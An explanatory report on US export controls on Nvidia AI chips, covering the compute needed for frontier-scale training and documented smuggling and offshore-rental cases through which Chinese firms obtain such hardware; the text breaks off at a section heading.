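# Smuggled chips and offshore GPU rental as a source of computing power for frontier-scale AI training

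## What the export controls cover and how companies get round them

The United States restricts the sale to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models. Most of these processors come from the American chip designer Nvidia. The restrictions date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has changed them repeatedly since. Chinese companies have still gained access to the restricted chips, mainly through smuggling and offshore rental. In smuggling, a company, usually in a third country, obtains the chips and moves them into China without the required US licence. In offshore rental, the chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, Thailand or another country, and a Chinese company pays to use them, usually over a network.

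It is hardly in dispute that Chinese companies use smuggled chips and rent GPUs offshore, but it is unclear whether these routes can support frontier training. Training a frontier model takes a great many closely connected chips for weeks or months, while a finished model can answer users from small groups of chips scattered anywhere. If smuggling and rental can supply the large connected groups, the controls make a frontier model more expensive for a Chinese company but do not limit who can train or publish one. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so one successful run would be enough to let anyone download and run a frontier model. If the two routes supply only the scattered groups, the controls still limit training, which is the step that matters most.

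The question became political in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of accessing such hardware remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

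### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. "AI chip" and "GPU" mean the same thing here. Accelerators normally come in servers of eight, connected by very fast links. Nvidia's newer designs put 72 in one rack and link them so closely that the rack works much like one big server. A cluster is a set of servers or racks joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Together, these links are called the interconnect, and data moves through it much more slowly once it leaves the server or rack.

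The chips are used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of data. The developer spreads the model and the data over all the chips. At each step, every chip computes its share of a small correction to the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can start, so a slow link delays the whole run. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and separate copies of the model can do this without communicating. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or generate data. One request needs at most a server or a rack, or a handful of them for the largest models.

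BIS measures a chip's speed in total processing performance, or TPP. According to National Law Review (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition), multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 does about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). Chips work faster on lower-precision numbers, so without the multiplication by bits, a manufacturer's figure would depend on which precision it quoted.

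H100-equivalents (H100e) measure a quantity of chips by the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips, at 36,000 TPP each, is about 164 H100e. The table gives the TPP and H100e of the chips that matter most here. The TPP figures for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 come from National Law Review, and the others are calculated with the same formula from Nvidia's published speeds.

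| Chip | TPP | H100e | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 0.32 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 1.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
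| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

H100e is a convenient unit, but it can mislead because it measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. The H20 is rated at only 0.15 H100e, yet its memory is faster than an H100's, and memory speed often limits inference. The unit also leaves out the interconnect, so ten thousand H100e of chips boxed in a warehouse count the same as ten thousand H100e in a working cluster.

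### The controls, 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to China, and for computers containing them, with a presumption that it would refuse most applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military reasons: weapons design, including nuclear weapons, as well as intelligence collection and the surveillance of citizens. The control covered chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The A100 and H100 met both thresholds.

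The link-speed test targeted the property that makes a chip useful in a cluster, but it was easy to design around. Nvidia cut the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, left their arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. For a year Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with the full arithmetic speed of an H100, and they bought a lot of them. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, put recent orders by Chinese technology companies for uncontrolled US chips at $5 billion, with waits of over half a year for delivery.

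BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS replaced the interconnect test with TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under control, so Chinese buyers lost access to the A800 and H800. Smaller chips were also controlled if they were dense enough. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS wanted to catch chips that had escaped the 2022 thresholds and "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications."

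Nvidia again made a chip, the H20, that fell just below the limits. The lower tier of the new control began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. From late 2023 to the spring of 2025 it was the best Nvidia chip that a company could ship to China without a licence. It was weak for pretraining but rather good for inference.

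The 2023 rules also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq, in an attempt to stop buyers from routing chips through neighbouring countries. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply any company, anywhere in the world, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer lawfully have H100s sent to its Singapore subsidiary without a licence.

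In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now also required a licence to export the H20, citing the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. Only weaker chips could still be exported without one. The administration kept the requirement but told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

The separate AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025), the aim was to keep large clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. Most of the requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would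 not enforce them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older controls on China remained in place, so Chinese buyers gained no new chips. The decision did remove the planned limit on how many chips could accumulate in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent them.

The withdrawal left sellers unsure whether a Chinese subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia still needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different section of the regulations, as part of the worldwide licence that BIS then stopped enforcing. BIS did not confirm that a licence was still needed until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese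 Firms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how many chips were shipped in the intervening year, and BIS did not make data centres already operating such chips switch them off. These purchases do not fit neatly into either route, because the chips did not enter China and the Chinese company owned them rather than renting them.

By then Washington had also reopened direct sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy it, with 25 percent going to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS carried this out on 15 January 2026 by moving chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The B200 and B300 are well above the TPP limit and stay barred. BIS's *Revision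 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets many conditions, including that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received and that a US laboratory must test samples before export. The change is still large, since an H200 has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and almost seven times that of an H20. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying abroad, so a firm in Hangzhou has a better chance of a licence for an H200 at home than for the same chip in Johor.

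### Smuggling and rental under US law

US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A licence requirement covers the first export, any later re-export from one foreign country to another, and any change of hands or use within a foreign country. A Malaysian trader who sends a server of H100s to Shenzhen without a licence therefore breaks US law, even if nobody in the deal is American. Even after the H200 opening, selling an H200 into China without a licence is still smuggling, and according to The Next Web, officials name the H200 among the chips that smugglers move.

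Rental is different because only data crosses a border. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network falls outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships the customer no goods, software or technology, and the industry relied on that opinion. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military or weapons use. Such a warning sign obliges a seller to check more carefully but does not ban rental, and in August 2026 The Next Web still called renting Nvidia chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia "perfectly legal".

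BIS now disputes this. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, which limits large-scale rental directly, it said that the 2023 control had covered some rental all along. The 2023 text required a licence for chips that were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS reads "for" as wider than "to". In a passage quoted in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls in the Cloud* (2026), BIS counts a chip as "for" a Chinese company if that company bought it, directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than half of its capacity.

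The wording allows that reading, but the agency's conduct over the three years in between is harder to reconcile with it. BIS never withdrew the 2009 opinion, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. The House passed legislation to that end, but it has not become law. National Law Review treats BIS's claim as retroactive lawmaking. For the cases in later sections, it is fair to say that companies and lawyers widely treated rental as lawful until November 2026, and that BIS now regards the largest arrangements, in which a Chinese company took more than half of a site, as violations since 2023. Even on BIS's reading, the 2023 control did not cover smaller tenancies.

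### Too few in total, or too few in one place

A supply of chips can be inadequate for a frontier training run in two ways, and a total in H100 equivalents (H100e) measures only one of them.

There may be too few chips in total to train a frontier model. A training run needs a certain number of arithmetic operations, so a developer with half the chips needs roughly twice the time. CNAS estimated that a frontier model in 2023 needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, though it said a developer could in theory use fewer or older ones at greater cost and over a longer time. A developer can only wait so long, because competitors' models keep improving during the run. The chips also have to be divided among all the companies that want them, and each company needs some for other work, including serving its users.

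A company may also have enough chips in total but too few in one place. In one building, on one fast network, 16,000 H100s (2,000 servers) form a serious training cluster. Spread across a hundred buildings, with twenty servers in each, they have the same H100e count and nearly the same inference capacity, but no building has more than 160 chips for pretraining a model. Splitting one training run across the buildings means the chips must constantly exchange results over links far slower than those inside a cluster.

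Smuggled servers arrive in batches, and the buyer has to find the power, networking equipment and engineers to connect them. A rented cluster can come already connected in a working data centre, which is one reason a thousand rented chips may be worth more to a developer than a thousand smuggled ones.

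## How much hardware a frontier-scale training run needs

Whether a stock of chips is too small depends on the size of the training run, and one formula links the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, used in a training run. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the average fraction of that peak that goes into useful training over the run. It is far below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips, and because the whole cluster sometimes stops.

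An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 35 percent utilisation, one H100 does about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time:

0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹

The 35 percent is an assumption, but it matches one large run for which the developer published unusually full figures. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 31 million H100-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35 percent of that maximum.

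### Three sizes of run

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 over 90 days, that would take about 7,400 H100s. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4, which would require about 186,000 H100s for 90 days. The third run in the table is a hypothetical one ten times as large as Grok 4's.

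| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Power if H100s | Power if B200s in racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,400 | 11 MW | 6 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 186,000 | 270 MW | 150 MW |
| Hypothetical | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 million | 2,700 MW | 1,500 MW |

The power columns assume about 1,450 watts for each H100 and 2,090 watts for each B200 in a 72-chip rack, the figures given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These include each chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, but not cooling. A B200 in such a rack does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it uses a little over half the electricity for the same work.

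A run of the hypothetical size may already have taken place. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but this probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth, since the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate has held since Grok 4, the largest run would reach 5 × 10²⁷ operations around the end of 2026. Nobody outside the laboratories can check this extrapolation.

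Published estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI rates its figure for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶, as high-precision because xAI and Musk disclosed much about the hardware and training time. For many other closed models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was more than four times too high.

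Training compute does not always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used 3.4 × 10²⁵, a difference within the margin of error. It estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and its analysts later judged that GPT-5, released that August, had probably used less. OpenAI appears to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pretraining run. So a company without enough chips for the year's largest training run may still be able to train one of that year's best models.

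Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year, with a range of two to six. At a factor of three, a developer could match Grok 4 a year later with 62,000 H100s instead of 186,000. Matching the previous year's frontier may be enough for many purposes, but such a run would not be frontier-scale.

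### Training for longer

The 90 days and the 35 percent are both open to change. The table shows how many H100s each run needs under other assumptions.

| Days and utilisation | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 25% | 10,400 | 260,000 | 2.6 million |
| 90 days, 35% | 7,400 | 186,000 | 1.9 million |
| 90 days, 50% | 5,200 | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| 180 days, 35% | 3,700 | 93,000 | 930,000 |
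| 270 days, 35% | 2,500 | 62,000 | 620,000 |

A company short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but it estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

A developer fixes much of its method and hardware when a training run starts, and both keep improving. Suppose the model has to be ready by a certain date. Starting a month later loses a month of computing, but the developer begins with better methods and can buy better chips. If the two together improve by a factor G each year, the value of a run of L years is proportional to L × G⁻ᴸ, which is greatest when L = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI's central figures for yearly improvement are a factor of 3 for methods and 1.35 for the computing power a dollar of hardware buys, so G is about 4 and the best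 length is about 8.6 months.

For a company that cannot buy better chips, only the improvement in methods counts against a long run, so G is 3 and the best length rises to about 11 months. The 270-day row is therefore a fair guess at how long a run a Chinese developer with a fixed stock of chips might attempt. Even at that length, a run of Grok 4's size needs 62,000 H100s, all working on one job for nine months.

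### Why the chips must be connected

The formula leaves out the results that chips must exchange at every step of pretraining. The amount depends on how the developer divides the work among them. Developers have to divide it because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one H100 would have needed about 3,500 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. There are three ways to do this, and developers usually combine them.

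In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer of the model. Each chip multiplies its own part of the layer's matrices, and the chips then add up their partial results before the next layer can start. They add up results twice per layer as data passes forward through the model, and twice more as corrections pass back.

In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model. Each chip runs its layers, passes the result to the chip holding the next ones, and later receives corrections from that chip. The last chips are idle until the first have finished, so developers split the data into small portions and send them through the chips one after another.

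Data parallelism uses several complete copies of the model. Each copy processes different text and calculates its own correction to the weights. Before the next step, all the copies average their corrections so they stay identical.

Meta's run used all three on 16,384 H100s. The eight chips in each server shared each layer, and sixteen servers held successive groups of layers, so each copy of the model took 128 chips, and there were 128 copies. Each step covered about 16 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and took about six seconds at the speed Meta reported.

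In that cluster, the links within a server were much faster than the links between servers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists a link speed of 900 gigabytes a second for an H200, the same as an H100's, and 1,800 for a B300. These figures combine both directions, so an H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its server. Between servers, the usual network card for an H100 sends 50 gigabytes a second, a ninth as much. The next table uses the published dimensions of Meta's model to estimate how much each chip sends per step and how long that would take over each link.

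| Method | What chips exchange | Sent per chip per step | Inside a server | Between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results in every layer | 240 GB | 0.5 s | 4.8 s |
| Pipeline | Results between groups of layers | 9 GB | under 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Data | Corrections to the weights | 20 GB | under 0.1 s | 0.4 s |

These are rough numbers, and real systems avoid part of the delay by computing and sending at the same time, but the differences are still large enough to matter. Tensor parallelism over the ordinary network would add nearly five seconds to a six-second step, so developers keep it inside a server or rack. Nvidia now links 72 chips in a rack so that more of them can share a layer at full speed. Pipeline and data parallelism work well over the network between servers if that network is fast. If each chip could send only one gigabyte a second, averaging the corrections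 would take 20 seconds and the run would take about four times as long. Links between distant sites are usually even slower, and splitting a run across them requires different training methods.

The same calculation shows why slowing the H800's links had so little effect on training. At 400 gigabytes a second in total, or 200 each way, its tensor traffic would take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.5, lengthening each step by about a tenth. A buyer could compensate with a tenth more chips.

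### Failures

A tightly connected run is also easy to interrupt. When one chip, cable or memory module fails, the other chips wait for results that never arrive, and the job stops. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them caused by hardware, in 54 days on its 16,384-chip cluster, or about one every three hours.

Developers deal with failures by saving the state of the model at short intervals and keeping spare servers connected to the network. When a server fails, the software swaps in a spare and restarts from the last saved state. Meta's cluster still did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. If each failure wastes ten minutes, including the work lost since the last save, one failure every three hours wastes about 5 percent of the cluster's time.

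Larger clusters are interrupted more often. At Meta's failure rate per chip, 186,000 H100s would have an interruption about every 16 minutes, and losing ten minutes each time would waste more than half of the run. A developer at that scale needs software that keeps the rest of the cluster training while the failed part is replaced. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a B200 cluster with the same computing power has fewer interruptions unless each chip fails more than 2.5 times as often as an H100. With either chip, the buyer needs spares beyond the number the formula gives, since spares add no training compute until something breaks.

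### The largest sites

A training run of Grok 4's size needs 186,000 H100s, more than any single site held until early 2025. Epoch AI lists a Google site in Nebraska as the largest in August 2024, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, reached 200,000 in February 2025. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

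By the summer of 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, also in Memphis. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated it at 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts, at a cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI had installed about 110,000 B200-type chips there by October 2025, another 110,000 of the B300 type by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by June. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the site at 1.5 million H100e.

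These figures count each B300-type chip as about 2.5 H100e, not the 3.4 that its TPP implies. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The B300's high TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for inference, so 2.5 is the better figure for training.

Ranking the sites by power gives a slightly different order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's 824-megawatt site in Abilene, Texas. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI estimates most of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

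The first block of Colossus 2 alone, at 278,000 H100e, could do a run of Grok 4's size in about 60 days. The whole site, at 1.5 million H100e, would need about 110 days for the 5 × 10²⁷ run. But no customer is likely to have the whole site for that long, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100e, a cluster of 186,000 H100e would cost about $6 billion. For comparison, a smuggling case may involve a few hundred million dollars' worth of servers.

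China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts. According to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, Epoch AI breaks this down into about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2, which matches the August figure for Colossus 2. Against 1.5 million H100e, the share is about 5 percent. Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as a rack of B200s.

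China has larger sites than Horinger. Epoch AI estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) that another Inner Mongolian site, possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e, and its table of sites lists about 130,000 for Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei. At 35 percent utilisation, a run of Grok 4's size would take nearly seven months at Horinger and a little over four at either of the larger sites. The 5 × 10²⁷ run would take more than three years at any of them.

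These times are probably optimistic because they assume that Huawei's chips reach the same utilisation as Nvidia's and that a developer could connect a whole site into one cluster. Horinger's capacity is in three buildings in two separate zones, the largest with about 40,000 H100e, and Epoch AI warns that the buildings it groups into one site "may or may not be networked together." Still, Chinese companies may already have domestic sites that could slowly complete a training run of Grok 4's size. Smuggled or rented chips would change what they can train only by providing a larger or faster cluster, or spare capacity for a laboratory's other work.

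Larger clusters exist within reach of Chinese companies. Epoch AI's table includes a campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia, run by the data-centre company DayOne, with about 280,000 H100e from January 2026, twice as many as Alibaba's site. The table doesn't list the chips' owner or user.

### What else a laboratory needs chips for

The final training run uses only part of a laboratory's computing power. Researchers first test ideas in many smaller runs, most of which never lead to a product, and afterward the laboratory needs computing power to serve its users.

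The best public figures on how an AI developer divides its compute are for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and gave research and development a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than about a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year. These figures don't separate out reinforcement learning, which can be a large part of the work on recent models.

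A laboratory does not need four times as many chips as its training cluster contains, because it can use the same chips for different things at different times. A 90-day run occupies a cluster for a quarter of the year, leaving the rest for experiments. Inference is harder to fit into this schedule because users need it during training runs too.

The leading laboratories have far more chips than a run of Grok 4's size requires. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's is 1 million to 2.5 million. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 3 percent of the yearly capacity of a fleet the size of OpenAI's, and a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about a quarter.

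Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. Because that range is so wide, it is best read as an informed impression. According to both sources, a laboratory with fewer chips can try fewer ideas.

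A company that follows the leaders can skip experiments whose results others have published, and if it releases its weights, other companies can run the model for many of its users. But it still has to run some experiments of its own, and a Chinese laboratory that gave its only large cluster to one training run for nine months would have little computing power left for experiments on how to train the next model.

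Scattered chips are more valuable than the formula suggests. Small experiments and most inference fit on a few servers, so a batch of smuggled servers that could never join a pretraining run can still take over this work and free H100s in the large cluster for the run.

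## How controlled chips are diverted into China

Until November 2026, a US company could sell H100 servers to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, but needed one to sell to a buyer in China. Smugglers exploit this difference. A company in a country where sellers need no licence orders the servers, declares that it will use them itself, and sends them on to China.

The evidence for diversion varies a lot in strength. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, while others deny the charges or have yet to stand trial. The two largest figures come from press reports that no court has tested.

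### From the server maker to the Chinese customer

Nvidia usually supplies its chips to server makers such as Dell, Gigabyte of Taiwan and the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which build and sell servers containing them. The fullest public account of how such servers reach China is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. In March 2026 the office charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

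According to prosecutors, Chinese customers bought servers through brokers. Liaw and Chang worked with the brokers and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers from Supermicro. Company-1 claimed to be the end user, meaning the company that would operate the servers, and the group prepared false documents to support the claim so that Supermicro would approve the orders. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then sent them on to China. Prosecutors also accuse the group of hiding the diversion from Supermicro's compliance staff and from US officials.

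Company-1's purchases would have needed no licence if its statement had been true. The scheme therefore depended on one false declaration to a server maker that had little way of checking it from a distance and a commercial reason to believe it.

Some smuggling chains are shorter. Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a small reseller near Los Angeles, and prosecutors accuse him of buying servers from American manufacturers and sending them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one of Lui's orders from the indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of his associates emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

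The payments also came through Malaysia. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026).

Lui's order works out at about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. That price can be used to roughly convert dollar amounts into numbers of chips.

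### Guilty pleas, charges and failed orders

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office says that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It also alleges that "massive quantities" went there over the whole period, but doesn't say how much of the remaining $2 billion that covers. News reports often call the whole $2.5 billion smuggled.

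eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the $510 million included servers with H200 and B200 chips. At Lui's price that sum would buy about 14,500 chips. B200 servers cost more, so the true number is probably lower, perhaps around 10,000. Even that is more than the 7,400 H100s that a run of GPT-4's size needs for 90 days, and it crossed the border in about three weeks. The timing may not be an accident, because the AI Diffusion Rule was about to require a licence for such sales.

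Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that servers went to China through this channel, but it does not establish Liaw's guilt or the full amount.

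Liaw's trial will start in March 2027 instead of November 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The court postponed it after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. The company is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In July, authorities in Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in a parallel inquiry. In August, the company's independent directors said they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but they published few details.

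The Lui case is at an earlier stage. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026 on three counts covering export controls, smuggling and money laundering. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 and included A100s and H100s. If all $300 million had been spent on H100 servers at the price of the Kuala Lumpur order, it would have bought about 8,500 chips. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have not made such a specific claim about the customer.

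According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI hardware out of the United States, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Two other businessmen were in custody on related allegations when the department announced the pleas.

Some of the groups were much smaller. In Florida, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals living in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the group allegedly sent 400 A100s, or 128 H100-equivalents, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January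 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise computers with H100s and the other containing 50 separate H200s.

Suppliers can also stop a diversion before any chip ships. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to buy servers for China through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* identifies the seller only as a California hardware company. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips. The deal failed because of one company's compliance checks. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

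In its defence, Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that its checks had worked well in this case and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us." It told Gerut that for large, complex systems "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", because the company does not service or support diverted machines.

The first reply is fair for cases like Zheng's, in which outsiders invented a new customer. But in the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that a director of the server maker arranged the orders himself, and checks on unfamiliar buyers do little to stop a supplier's own executive. The second reply concerns whether a buyer can run a large cluster without Nvidia's help once the servers arrive, which is a separate question from how they get there.

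### Megaspeed
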